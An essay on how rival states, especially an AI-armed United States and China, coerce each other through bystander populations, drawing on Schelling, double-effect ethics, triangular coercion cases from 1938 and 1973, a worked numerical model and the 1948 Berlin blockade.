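# Bystander populations as leverage, hostages and battlegrounds between AI-armed rivals

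## What it means to use a bystander population as an instrument

In 1847, during its war with Mexico, the United States Army shelled the port of Veracruz for forty-eight hours. The city's foreign consuls then asked the American commander, General Winfield Scott, for a truce so that women, children and neutrals could leave. Scott refused because he was counting on pressure from the people inside to help force a surrender. He added that his men would fire on anyone, soldier or civilian, who tried to get out. The economist Thomas Schelling (1966) told the story in *The Diplomacy of Violence* to explain why the Americans did not have to say what they could do to Mexico City when they reached it.

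The neutrals in Veracruz had no part in the quarrel, but Scott used them anyway. The temptation to do this is probably strongest in a *stalemate*, when neither side can win without unacceptable losses and neither will concede. Each side then looks for pressure it can apply elsewhere, often on a *bystander population*: people who can be harmed by a dispute even though their government is not a party to it or they have no say in it. Many of them live in *non-aligned* countries, which have not committed themselves to either rival's camp. Non-alignment is only a political stance, unlike *neutrality*, a legal status that gives a state staying out of a war duties as well as rights. The rivals that matter most today, chiefly the United States and China, are *AI-armed*, meaning that their military, cyber and economic power rests increasingly on advanced artificial intelligence.

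### Coercion and the power to hurt

Coercion is the use of threatened or limited harm to change what someone else chooses to do. *Coercion Theory*, Biddle's introduction for military officers, follows Schelling in dividing it into deterrence and compellence. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep an adversary from starting something, and compellence is a threat meant to make an adversary do something or stop what it is already doing. A deterrer inflicts pain if the adversary acts, while a compeller usually inflicts it until the adversary complies. The political scientist Alexander Downes, whom Biddle cites, reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time.

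Threats work either by denial, convincing an adversary that its campaign will fail, or by punishment, making the campaign hurt too much to be worth it. Harm to bystanders is nearly always punishment, since it does little to weaken the rival's forces.

Schelling distinguished coercion from what he called brute force. A state that uses brute force takes what it wants, or holds what it has, and only the enemy's strength matters. Coercion uses the power to hurt to influence what the enemy chooses to do. Inflicting suffering gains nothing by itself and helps the coercer only if somebody changes course to make it stop. The target must therefore be able to avoid the harm by giving way, and must know this. Every coercive threat carries a promise that the harm will end, or never come, if the target complies, because a target that expects the harm regardless has no reason to comply. If yielding would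 be worse for the target than the harm, it will endure the harm.

Schelling described hostages as the power to hurt "in its purest form". A captor who kills the hostage loses this power because, as Biddle points out, the other side no longer has a reason to concede.

Two states whose armies are too evenly matched for either to win may still be able to hurt each other terribly. Schelling had in mind the Soviet Union, which nobody thought could seize Chicago but nobody doubted could destroy it. In a stalemate, brute force can achieve little more, but the power to hurt keeps its value. Hurting the rival's own citizens invites the same in return, so people elsewhere may look like a less risky place to apply pressure, because their governments usually cannot retaliate on that scale.

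Inflicting pain works as coercion only if it reaches someone who cares about it and has the power to decide. During the early raids on London in 1940, Churchill worried that Londoners might panic, but a few casualties were not going to coerce him. Schelling observed that his government saw the bombs as a cause of inefficiency. A government that can view the bombing of its own capital that way can more easily view the suffering of strangers that way. The suffering of bystanders therefore has bargaining value only if the rival cares about them, or needs something that they or their government can withhold. Political scientists call coercing a rival through a third party triangular coercion.

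### Leverage, hostage, battleground

Using bystanders as *leverage* depends on their own actions. A rival presses them, or their government, until they do something that hurts the other side. They might close a base to it, or drop its suppliers to keep their own access to advanced chips.

*Hostages* are people whose safety or supplies someone puts at risk to make somebody else give way. They don't have to do anything themselves. In an account that Schelling repeats, Genghis Khan marched captives, including women, children and aged fathers, ahead of his army so that any town that resisted would kill them first.

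A *battleground* population lives where the rivals choose to fight, or to have others fight for them. In a proxy war, an outside patron tries to weaken its rival by arming, funding or directing a local side. The patron wants territory, recruits, or simply a way to wear the rival down far from home.

Using a population as an instrument differs from harming it as a side effect. A war that closes a shipping lane may raise the price of bread on another continent even though nobody planned the increase or gained from it. The two kinds of harm can look identical to the victim. Schelling illustrated this with the American wars against the Comanches. Hunting them down and exterminating them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion, but the pain might have looked much the same either way.

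### Would the plan work without them?

A rough test is to ask whether the plan would still work if these people were absent. If it would, their suffering is a side effect. If it would not, the planner is using them. (People whom an army kills because it wants their land are victims of a third sort of wrong, since their absence would have suited the army even better.)

The idea comes from a long debate in ethics over the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm to innocent people is harder to justify when the agent intends it as a means than when the agent merely foresees it. The usual illustration compares a terror bomber, who kills civilians to frighten their government into surrender, with a tactical bomber, who hits a military facility knowing that some civilians will die. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, drew the distinction differently. In what he called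 direct agency, people are harmed because the agent deliberately involves them in something to further his purpose through their involvement. In indirect agency, the agent either doesn't intend to involve the victims in this way, or does intend it but their involvement plays no part in their harm. Quinn thought direct agency was harder to justify because the agent not only harms the victim but also presumes, offensively, that the victim is available for his purposes. Philosophers often call such use opportunistic because the agent benefits from the victim's presence.

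Taken literally, the test of whether a plan would still work if the people were absent can give the wrong answer. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that a terror bomber needs the civilians only to *seem* dead, as McMahan (1994) explains in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*. If they hid in deep shelters until after the surrender without their government knowing, the plan would succeed just as well, so the test would imply that the bomber never needed them. The test should instead ask whether the plan would work if the people were absent *and the target knew it*. The bomber's plan would then fail, because the enemy government would know that the city was empty and nobody there was under threat.

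A more serious objection is to the moral weight placed on the distinction. In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) imagine a bomb on a timer beside some valuable books in a library. In one version, a man sends an unsuspecting woman, Mary, to carry the bomb away from the books, and it kills her. In the other, he carries it himself to the far table where Mary is working, sets it down and runs. An empty table would have served him equally well, so on Quinn's principle the second killing should be easier to justify. Fischer and colleagues find this unacceptable, and it is hard to disagree. States do the equivalent when they move a fight onto foreign soil to protect their own cities, and people who live there die even though the states did not need them to be there.

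So the test is a poor measure of guilt, but it helps predict which planners will resist any rule that protects bystanders. A planner who harms people as a side effect can often spare them and keep the plan, perhaps with some inconvenience, but one who is using them cannot spare them without giving up the plan.

Nuclear deterrence is a hard case because the people it uses go unharmed for as long as it works. A threat to destroy cities depends on there being people in them, so by the test they are instruments. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared deterrence to preventing road deaths by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) agreed that deterrence turns American and Russian civilians into mere means, but he thought the comparison overlooked that they are "hostages who lead normal lives." Ramsey's babies would suffer, as did the civilians whom German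 officers forced to ride on military trains in the Franco-Prussian War to deter saboteurs. Walzer thought the wrong lay in the threat itself, which is a standing readiness to commit murder, but he still found it defensible compared with what it was meant to prevent. Unlike these citizens of the rival powers, the people of a neutral country downwind are not instruments by the test, because no deterrent plan needs them, even though fallout could kill them in great numbers as a side effect.

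Another reason Veracruz is a hard case is that one siege involved both kinds of harm. To the extent that Scott's bombardment was meant to break the garrison, it would have served that purpose in a town with no civilians. His order to shoot anyone who left would have been pointless without civilians to keep in. The test therefore has to be applied to each decision separately, and the same is true of battlegrounds. A patron in a proxy war needs the local fighters it arms but may have no use for the villagers caught between the lines.

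### The stability–instability paradox

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder gave a reason to expect that deadlocked nuclear powers would still fight smaller wars. The more confident both sides are that neither will start a nuclear war, the safer a small war looks, because it seems less likely to grow into a nuclear one. Robert Jervis, who helped to develop this idea, known as the stability–instability paradox, ended up doubting its force because no challenger could be sure of keeping the situation under control.

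Statistical tests of the paradox have produced conflicting results. Rauchhaus (2009) compared pairs of states across the international system. When only one of the two had nuclear weapons, disputes and war were more likely. When both had them, the odds of war fell steeply, but the states took more risks in low-intensity disputes, much as Snyder would have predicted. Bell and Miller (2015) corrected some weaknesses in that study, in part by controlling for whether a pair had fought before, and found that pairs with two nuclear states were no more prone to conflict than others.

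Much depends on the choice of comparison. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, calculated average conflict levels between pairs of states from 1954 to 2010, using an index built from records of militarised disputes:

| Nuclear-armed states in the pair | Pairs | Years of data, all pairs | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
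| Both | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

These figures support Snyder less strongly than they first appear to. The non-nuclear pairs include thousands like Tanzania and Turkey, which would have little to fight about with or without the bomb. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no conflict at all, and India and Pakistan raise the group's average with 3.54, compared with 1.09 for the United States and China. The enmity may also have come before the weapons.

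To get round this, Bailo and Goldsmith took three pairs (India and Pakistan, China and India, North Korea and the United States) and built an artificial twin for each by blending other pairs, to represent the same relationship without nuclear weapons on both sides. Only one of the three fitted the paradox. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, asked a question closer to Snyder's own, whether the *stability* of the balance matters among states that all have nuclear weapons. He argued from a model and a new dataset that conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first. The paradox implies this result, which is probably the best statistical support it has.

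Robert Powell, whose model Bailo and Goldsmith discuss, argues that Pakistan could start the limited Kargil war of 1999 because the danger of nuclear escalation kept India from making full use of its larger army. If he is right, small wars can result from an unstable nuclear balance as well as a stable one.

None of these tests bears directly on bystanders, because the scores record what two states did to each other and mostly leave out wars fought through clients in a third country. The paradox plausibly extends to such wars, since a fight between other people's soldiers is about as far from a nuclear exchange as two rivals can get while still fighting, but the evidence for this has to come from history.

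### The rivals in late 2026

Analysts who call the United States and China deadlocked usually mean in trade and technology, not nuclear weapons. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties* recounts how each threatened in 2025 to cut the other off from critical minerals or technologies, then backed away. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Washington cut one set of tariffs from 20 to 10 percent and paused a draft rule that would have extended its export controls. Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that much modern industry depends on. Kelly and Hirson, in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*, attribute the calm to each side's recognition of how much economic harm the other could do. That recognition also gives both a reason to reduce their dependence on each other,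 and if they succeed, the reason for the truce will be gone.

In *The U.S.-China Superpower Stalemate* (2026), Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, called the result "mutually assured disruption". He wrote that the truce did not stop pressure from moving elsewhere. Washington kept tightening technology controls, sanctioned Chinese entities tied to Iranian oil and approved an $11 billion arms package for Taiwan. Beijing tightened its restrictions on industrial supply chains and ordered Chinese refiners not to comply with the American sanctions. Neither wanted their basic trade relationship to collapse. *Pacific Dialogue*, in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, also acknowledged that the real outcome of 2025 might be "a stalemate with no winners".

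Others deny that the contest is level or deadlocked. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Atlantic Council's *The US didn’t have a strong plan for the Shenzhen summit* (2026) judged that Beijing and Moscow gained at Washington's expense. In AI, Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported major Chinese advances, which suggests that the balance is still shifting. Some in Washington believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, AI able to match people at nearly all mental work, will gain a permanent advantage. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, disputes this. If that view is right, the deadlock will last only until one country builds such a system, and each side has less reason to accept limits in the meantime. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, go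 further and question how real the race is, noting that the US and Chinese governments were expected to continue talking about AI in Shenzhen.

Third countries are already part of the contest. The United States and China are both seeking AI partnerships in Southeast Asia, according to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026). Vashistha (2026) complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that most of the world has little say in how the technology is built, tested or governed. In the American Enterprise Institute's *A Summit That Distracted from Global Conflict’s Future* (2026), the historian Hal Brands argued that great-power proxy wars have become the norm, citing Ukraine, Hormuz and the Red Sea. Not everyone on that list is a bystander, since Ukraine's government is a party to the war there.

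## How one state coerces another through a third

A government that cannot coerce its rival directly may be able to coerce someone the rival depends on. *Re-conceptualizing Triangular Coercion in International Relations* (Sobelman, 2022) models this strategy with three actors. The *coercer* wants a concession but has little direct leverage. The *target* is resilient, meaning it can withstand whatever the coercer can do to it. The *intermediary* has something the target needs but would otherwise stay out of the dispute.

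The coercer begins by threatening or hurting the intermediary. The intermediary had no quarrel with the target before, but now it will suffer for as long as the target holds out, so their interests clash. The intermediary then presses the target, using whatever the target needs from it as leverage. If this works, the intermediary's pressure makes the target concede what it had refused the coercer.

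Sobelman breaks the strategy down into vulnerability, resilience and leverage. A country can be resilient towards one state and vulnerable to another, so a coercer that lacks leverage of its own tries to use another state's. In October 1973 Israel was resilient towards the Soviet Union, which could do little to it short of going to war. Israel was vulnerable to the United States, which was flying in weapons for its army and had leverage because it could withhold them.

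One drawback of working through a third party, as Lieberman points out in *Deterrence and Triangular Coercion*, is that a state reveals it lacks either the means or the resolve to deal with the target itself.

### Moscow, Washington and the Third Army

Sobelman counts the end of the 1973 war as a Soviet success. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel early that October, but by 22 October Israeli troops had crossed the Suez Canal and were close to cutting off Egypt's Third Army on the opposite bank. That day the United Nations Security Council called for a ceasefire on terms that Washington and Moscow had negotiated. Declassified records in *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003) show that US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger undermined the ceasefire within hours. He told Israeli Prime Minister Golda Meir that if her forces moved during the night while he was flying home, there would be "no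 violent protests from Washington." They moved that night and went on to encircle the Third Army.

In a letter to President Nixon on 24 October, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed that the two superpowers send troops together to enforce the ceasefire. If the Americans would not join in, he wrote, the Soviet Union would have to consider acting alone. Brezhnev had added that sentence himself, and according to Burr, who draws on the recollections of the former Soviet insider Victor Israelyan, nobody in the Politburo meant to send troops. Brezhnev's threat put the peace between two nuclear powers at risk, which endangered people far beyond the Middle East.

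The Americans at first responded with defiance and raised the alert level of their nuclear forces. Two days later, though, Kissinger told the Israeli ambassador, Simcha Dinitz, that Israel would "not be permitted to destroy the army", and sent him a copy of Brezhnev's latest message to show how urgent the matter was. Israel had until eight the next morning to let non-military supplies through, or Washington would join other governments in taking the issue to the Security Council. Meir refused to make an offer. Kissinger then passed on an Egyptian proposal for direct talks, on condition that a supervised convoy could reach the Third Army, and Israel accepted at 6:20.

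It is less certain that Soviet pressure was the cause. Arab oil producers, angered by the American airlift, had stopped selling oil to the United States, and Kissinger told oil executives that he was anxious not to give the producers further grievances. He also wanted Egypt to depend on Washington for a settlement and hoped to sideline Moscow in the region's diplomacy. The destruction of Egypt's Third Army would have spoiled that. He did tell Meir on 2 November that his only concern about the Third Army was that the affair made Brezhnev look like a fool, but he was trying to win a concession from her, and it was convenient to blame the Russians. The Soviet threat probably added urgency to something Washington already had reasons to want. If so, 1973 was an easy case for a coercer, because pressing Israel was less of a sacrifice for the intermediary than it might have been.

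The oil embargo was a second attempt to coerce Israel through the United States, and it also put pressure on America's allies. West Germany had let American planes use bases on its soil during the airlift. After the ceasefire, it objected to Israeli ships loading American munitions at Bremerhaven, and its ambassador told Kissinger that its credibility in the Arab world was at stake. Although West Germany could not dictate American policy on Israel, it could try to stop arms shipments from its own port. A non-aligned country caught between the United States and China is more likely to be in West Germany's position than in America's, though West Germany was an American ally and had much more to lose by offending Washington than such a country would.

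### Munich, 1938

Sobelman argues that Hitler could not coerce Czechoslovakia directly in 1938, so he manipulated its friends, Britain and France, into doing it for him. French ministers flew to London on 18 September to confer with the British government, and the two allies pressed Czechoslovakia to accept German demands over the Sudetenland, its largely German-speaking borderlands. As The New York Review of Books recounts, the Czech government faced an imminent German attack with no help from the Western democracies, and it gave up a fifth of the country without fighting. Britain, France, Germany and Italy made the agreement without Czechoslovakia.

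Czechoslovakia depended on its alliance with France for protection. A French refusal to fight was therefore devastating, and Germany could exploit this by making the French and British afraid of war. Hitler could not have coerced a country with no allies in this way, although he might simply have invaded it. Any small state that cannot do without an outside guarantee faces the same danger, since a rival can gain leverage over that state by frightening its guarantor.

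Unlike the bystanders at Veracruz, Britain and France were great powers, and they shifted the burden of the threat onto someone weaker. The people who lived in the transferred territory had the least say.

### Lebanon and the problem of weak governments

In Sobelman's third case, coercion failed. In the 1990s Israel tried to force the Lebanese government to restrain Hezbollah, the armed movement fighting Israeli troops from Lebanese territory. The people of Lebanon suffered for it, most of all in the bombardments of 1993 and 1996, but Hezbollah went on fighting.

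Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili offer an explanation for such failures in their book *Triadic Coercion*. They define the term as threats or strikes against a state to make it act against an armed group that it shelters or assists, according to English's (2019) review of the same title. They studied seventy years of conflict among Israel, such groups and the Arab states on Israel's borders. They found that the strategy can work only against a strong regime, because a government needs political cohesion and capable institutions to take on an armed group, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern author illuminates an evolving feature of the international security landscape*. Lebanon in the 1990s had just come out of a long civil war, and Syrian troops were still in the country.

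South Asian Voices' *Analyzing Triadic Coercion in South Asia* applied the argument outside the Middle East, to India's dealings with Bhutan and Pakistan over militant groups, and also concluded that the strength of the host regime mattered. This support is modest, because Pearlman and Atzili had cautioned that India's case needed fuller investigation.

The finding may not apply to every kind of demand. Disarming a militia is among the hardest things to ask of a weak government. Banning a foreign supplier or closing a port to one country's ships is much easier, and a government too weak to disarm Hezbollah might do either by decree. For demands like these, the kind of weakness that made Lebanon a poor intermediary would make a country a good one, because its government could comply but could not easily resist.

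Pearlman and Atzili also asked why Israel kept pressing governments that were too weak to comply. They attribute this to strategic culture, the beliefs and habits that lead officials to regard a response as necessary even when it is likely to backfire. A coercer with such a culture may keep hurting people even after it sees that doing so achieves nothing.

### Hostages, patrons and mixtures of the two

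*Theorising indirect coercion* (Smetana and Ludvík, 2019) sorts these strategies into hostage-taking, patron–client and composite types, according to how the coercer draws in the intermediary. An earlier volume of case studies by Smetana, Ludvík and colleagues groups its cases into three "orders" that seem to correspond to these types.

In hostage-taking, the target gives in out of concern for the intermediary. The volume's example is Iran, which tried to deter the United States between 2003 and 2015 by threatening Israel. Oman Observer's *How Iran gained leverage in the war* (2026) reports that Sobelman sees the same logic in Iran's attacks on its Gulf neighbours in 2026.

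A patron–client strategy needs an intermediary that can control the target. Turkey spent much of the 1990s pressing Syria over its support for the PKK, the Kurdish group then fighting the Turkish state. Syria expelled the group's leader, Abdullah Öcalan, in 1998 under threat of a Turkish attack. Syria's rulers firmly controlled their country, so the outcome fits Pearlman and Atzili's argument.

Composite strategies combine the two. The coercer threatens the target directly, and the target's patron, worried for its client or afraid of being drawn into a war, tells the client to concede. Munich is one example, and Soviet threats against Britain and France during the Suez crisis of 1956 are apparently another, with the United States as the patron.

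None of Sobelman's three cases closely resembles a contest between the United States and China. In 1938 and 1973 the intermediary was a great power and the target was a smaller state that depended on it. In Lebanon the target was an armed movement on the intermediary's soil. In a US–China deadlock the target would be a superpower, and very few third countries have the kind of leverage over either that Washington had over Israel. A coercer would therefore have to rely on the rival's concern for the third country, or on something that country could withhold, such as a base, a mineral or a market. The 1973 case shows that coercing a government through an intermediary can work, but it would probably work less often against a superpower.

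### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a large state wants its rival to abandon a military outpost. It threatens to cut off fuel to a small country unless that country closes its main port to the rival's ships. The numbers in this example are made up, and a loss of one unit matters equally to each government.

Losing the fuel would do the small country 50 units of harm. Its government thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the coercer will carry out the threat if the country refuses, and a 10 percent chance that the fuel will stop even if it complies. Complying therefore reduces its expected harm by (0.8 − 0.1) × 50 = 35 units. Closing the port would do it 20 units of harm through lost trade and the rival's anger. Since 35 is more than 20, it closes the port.

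The closure does 30 units of harm to the rival. The rival values the outpost at only 25, so it withdraws to get the port reopened. The coercer values the withdrawal at 40 and expects to lose 15 through the whole effort, so the threat is worth making.

All three conditions must hold. The intermediary has to lose more by refusing than by pressing the target, the target has to lose more by holding out than by yielding, and the coercer has to gain more than it spends. Changing a single number is enough to break the plan:

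| What is different | Number changed | Condition that fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is indifferent because it can use other ports | Its loss from the closure falls from 30 to 10 | 10 is less than the outpost's value of 25 | The port closes and the target stays put |
| The intermediary has a shield, such as a fuel reserve | Threatened harm falls from 50 to 25 | Avoidable harm of 17.5 is less than the 20 it costs to press | The intermediary refuses |
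| The intermediary is powerless to enforce a closure | Chance that the closure holds falls from 100 to 25 percent | Expected pressure of 7.5 is less than 25 | The port stays mostly open and the target stays put |
| The intermediary fights back | The coercer's cost rises from 15 to 45 | 45 is more than the 40 it hopes to gain | The threat no longer pays |
| Nobody believes the coercer's promise to stop | Chance of harm despite compliance rises from 10 to 60 percent | Avoidable harm of 10 is less than 20 | The intermediary refuses |

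The small country can be harmed even when the coercion fails. If the rival can use other ports, the small country still loses 20 by closing its own, and the coercer gains nothing. If nobody believes the coercer's promise, the government expects to lose 40 by refusing (80 percent of 50) and 50 by complying (60 percent of 50, plus the 20 from closing the port), so it refuses and is still likely to go without fuel. Distrust of such promises was reasonable after Munich, since Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands less than six months later.

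A rival's indifference to the small country's people can make things worse for them. Suppose the coercer treats the small country purely as a hostage, so that the port doesn't matter and the rival would give way only to spare the people there. The avoidable harm is 35 and the outpost is worth 25, so the rival would have to count each unit of their suffering as more than 0.71 of a unit of its own. Few governments care that much about foreigners. If the rival counts it at a tenth, the threat works only once the total harm is above about 357 units, seven times as much as before. A coercer might decide that taking hostages won't work against such a rival, or it might decide to hurt them more.

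Lieberman is more interested in the first possibility. He argues that pressure through a third party depends on the target's unwillingness to see that party suffer, and that it weakens once the target decides to accept that suffering for the sake of a lasting settlement. He may well be right about the target's decision, but this offers little comfort to the third party, whose own friends are now prepared to let it suffer.

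The example holds the coercer's demand fixed, but real coercers can adjust theirs. If the rival would lose only 10 units from the port's closure, the coercer could demand something the rival values at less than 10. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models this choice with two players. The coercer makes a single demand, and if the target rejects it, they fight a war that harms both and that either may win. A larger demand gains the coercer more if the target accepts, but it makes war more likely.

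In Sechser's model, coercers demand less of determined targets, so threats against those targets succeed more often. Powerful coercers demand more and may fail more often as a result. The model leaves out intermediaries, but if these results carry over, a great power that can easily hurt a third country will be tempted to demand something from its rival that no amount of pressure on that country could secure. The third country would then suffer without the rival giving in.

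### What a protection can change

If one failed condition is enough to stop the plan, a protection needs to change only one of them. It can reduce the harm a coercer can do, make the intermediary less useful for moving the target, or raise the coercer's cost. A partial change can be enough. In the example, a reserve that cut the possible harm from 50 to 28 would mean the small country lost less by refusing than by complying. The rival could make the port useless to the coercer by finding other routes for just over a sixth of what it would lose. The coercer's cost would have to rise much further, from 15 to above 40. With other numbers, the ranking of these changes by size would differ.

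Reducing the possible harm helps even if the coercer miscalculates. A country with a fuel reserve loses less when its supply is cut off, whether or not the coercer foresaw that the threat would fail. The other two kinds of protection work by persuading the coercer not to begin, so they help only if it notices them and acts sensibly. For example, Lebanon's government was of little use to Israel as an intermediary, but this did not spare the Lebanese.

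A country often depends on another state to make it less useful as leverage. The small country in the example can stockpile fuel, but only the rival can arrange to use other ports. The rival may be slow to do so if the people who would suffer in a crisis are not its own.

Most advice to vulnerable states is about making coercion harder or more damaging for the coercer. Small Wars Journal (2026) recommends three strategies to middle powers: military indigestibility (being too hard to conquer), collaborative shielding through partnerships, and economic indispensability. The first makes an attack more damaging for the attacker. Several Gulf states tried to do this in 2026 when, according to The Soufan Center's *Widening War Carries Risks for Tehran as Well as Washington* (2026), they dropped their old taboo against direct military retaliation. Partnerships can have the same effect, though Czechoslovakia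 was pressured through its own partners.

Being indispensable can put a country at greater risk, depending on who needs its goods. If the coercer needs them, the country is safer, because cutting it off would hurt the coercer too. But if the target needs them, the coercer has more reason to threaten the country, because it has become a better intermediary. A country that sells something essential to both sides is partly protected and partly exposed, and the balance can change when one side finds another supplier. This applies to any government that hopes to stay safe by making itself important to both Washington and Beijing.

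The ability to inflict heavy losses may not help a country if the coercer doesn't foresee them. In 1939 Stalin demanded territory and bases from Finland to protect Leningrad from a German attack. Finland was a third country between two rivals, although Stalin wanted its land rather than its influence over Berlin. Finland refused, and he invaded, expecting an easy victory. Perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died in the war, as Sechser recounts, and Stalin might have asked for less had he foreseen such losses. Finland held out for more than three months and then gave up more territory than he had first demanded.

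## West Berlin, 1948 to 1961: a city's supplies as leverage

After the Second World War the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France each occupied a zone of Germany and a sector of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. The three Western sectors depended on railways, roads and canals that crossed Soviet-held territory. On 24 June 1948 Soviet officials closed these routes to supplies from the West, blaming "technical difficulties". They also cut off electricity from the eastern part of the city and banned sales of food from the surrounding zone. *The Air Force Can Deliver Anything*, Harrington's history of the airlift that followed, puts the population of the Western sectors at 2.2 million. PBS quotes an estimate of about 2.5 million from General Lucius Clay, the American military governor.

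### What Moscow wanted

By the end of 1947 the four powers were deadlocked over Germany's future, and the three Western powers began planning a separate West German state with its own currency. Stalin feared a revived Germany allied to his capitalist rivals. In March 1948 Soviet leaders decided to restrict Western traffic to Berlin step by step until the West gave up its plans. Harrington describes Berlin's role in this strategy as "something of a hostage".

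That same month, though, Stalin told German communist leaders that they might succeed in driving the Western powers out of Berlin. The two aims conflicted, because if the West left, Moscow would have the city but nothing to trade for the larger prize. In *Blockaded Victors*, a collection of essays by historians at three Berlin museums, Müller-Toovey, Hansen and colleagues caution that the Moscow archives remain closed and that nobody can fully explain what Stalin intended.

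A trial run in April shows why the plan needed civilians. Soviet officials at first interfered only with trains serving the Western garrisons. Clay had 327 tons of supplies flown in over ten days and told Washington that the garrisons could carry on indefinitely. But the garrisons were only a few thousand soldiers, and almost nobody believed planes could feed the whole city. Western officials had considered a full blockade and had no answer to it, but they didn't expect one, because they thought Moscow would not be foolish enough to starve Berliners in public.

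### Supplying the city by air

When the blockade began, the Western sectors had enough food for 36 days and coal for 45, according to Lumen Learning's *The Berlin Blockade*. Müller-Toovey and colleagues put the city's needs at 5,000 tons a day. An American colonel with a slide rule calculated that delivering this would take 225 large transport planes, nearly the whole American air cargo fleet. President Truman's advisers favoured withdrawing, but he refused.

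Harrington's monthly totals give these daily averages, in short tons of 2,000 pounds:

| Month | Tons flown in per day |
|---|---|
| July 1948 | 2,200 |
| September 1948 | 4,700 |
| November 1948 | 3,800 |
| January 1949 | 5,500 |
| April 1949 | 7,800 |

The airlift fell short of 5,000 tons a day in every month of 1948. By the time it ended in September 1949, American and British crews had delivered 2.3 million tons in about 278,000 flights. Coal made up 68 percent of the cargo and food 23 percent. The busiest day was in April 1949, when 1,398 flights brought in nearly 13,000 tons. Eighty-six people died in the operation, according to U.S. Army Garrison Wiesbaden (2024). Seven of the dead were German passengers on a British plane that crashed near Lübeck.

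Berliners made up part of the shortfall themselves. The blockade mainly stopped goods traffic, and people could still cross the city on foot or by bicycle. They took trains out to the countryside, bartered with farmers and smuggled the food home. Müller-Toovey and colleagues estimate that they brought in 73,000 tons this way between July and October 1948. If food made up the same share of the cargo in those months as over the whole airlift, the planes delivered about 110,000 tons of it. Comparing by weight somewhat overstates the smugglers' contribution, since most of what they carried was potatoes and other vegetables, but they were clearly a major source of food.

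Moscow also offered to feed anyone in the Western sectors who registered for rations in the East. About 100,000 people accepted, fewer than one in twenty, mostly in the winter months.

### Who would have to shoot first

To reopen the roads, the Western powers would have had to send an armed convoy through territory where Soviet forces greatly outnumbered their own. Clay wanted to try it. Curtis LeMay, the American air commander in Europe, intended to attack every Soviet airfield in eastern Germany if the convoy met serious resistance. But Soviet troops could have stopped the convoy without a battle by blowing up the bridges ahead. The Western powers would then have had to turn back or start the fighting.

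In the air, however, Western planes could reach Berlin without firing on anyone, and Soviet forces could stop them only by shooting them down, which would have risked war with the only country that had atomic weapons. Truman made that risk clearer by sending B-29s, a type of bomber that could carry atomic weapons, to Britain. Even before the blockade, a Soviet fighter had collided with a British airliner, killing everyone aboard both aircraft. Soviet fighters harassed planes during the airlift, but Moscow never closed the air routes by force. It had begun the blockade expecting the West to face a choice between retreat and war, but once the airlift worked, Moscow faced a similar choice itself.

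Legal rights seem to have mattered less. The four powers agreed in 1945 on three air corridors to Berlin. Müller-Toovey and colleagues say that the West had no comparable binding agreement for the land routes, while Harrington says that written agreements existed and Moscow ignored them. If Harrington is right, the air agreement held and the land agreements failed because Moscow could close a land route with a barrier but could close an air corridor only through violence.

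In an interview for ADST, an American diplomatic oral-history archive, the former diplomat William Lloyd Stearman argued that ground forces could have broken the blockade. Soviet troops might have let a convoy through, but the airlift had the advantage of not requiring the West to test this.

Holding Berlin hostage also had a weakness that did not depend on the airlift. Threats against the city were frightening because it mattered so much, but for the same reason Western leaders had strong grounds not to give in. They believed that retreating would destroy American credibility and wreck their plans for Western Europe.

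### Restraint, trade and the residents' own choices

Müller-Toovey and colleagues argue that Moscow never meant to starve the city. They point to the offer of rations, the many gaps in the blockade and the talks that continued throughout. The economies of East and West Berlin were so closely connected that sealing off one would have damaged the other. Their argument usefully corrects the popular story that only the airlift kept the city from starving. But it doesn't show that the blockade was harmless or that Moscow wasn't using the residents as leverage, since a hostage-taker may hope never to hurt anyone. If Stalin feared a war, that would also partly explain Soviet restraint in the air.

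The Soviets may have had a second aim in offering rations. If most West Berliners had registered in the East to get them, they would have undermined the Western claim to be protecting them, and Moscow would have gained from their cooperation as well as their hardship. Their refusal denied Moscow that gain. Refusing was easier because coal came in by air, people fetched potatoes by bicycle, and the winter was mild.

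The Western powers answered with a counter-blockade. In July 1948 the British and Americans stopped rail deliveries to the Soviet zone, which had included 250,000 tons of coal and 30,000 tons of steel a month. By February 1949 they were also blocking freight that crossed their zones to or from the rest of the Soviet bloc. Harrington thinks the counter-blockade hurt, and notes that one of the first things the Soviet negotiator asked was whether trade would fully resume. *Blockaded Victors* judges that it had little effect outside Berlin. In 1952, American officials planning for a second blockade couldn't settle the question. Their study, the CIA's *Report of the Economic Countermeasures Working Group*, records that the Soviet zone's imports from other Western countries rose during the blockade, and that most analysts thought the airlift and world opinion had influenced Moscow more. It also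 records that the American military attaché in Moscow found it suggestive that talks began less than two weeks after the ban on transit freight.

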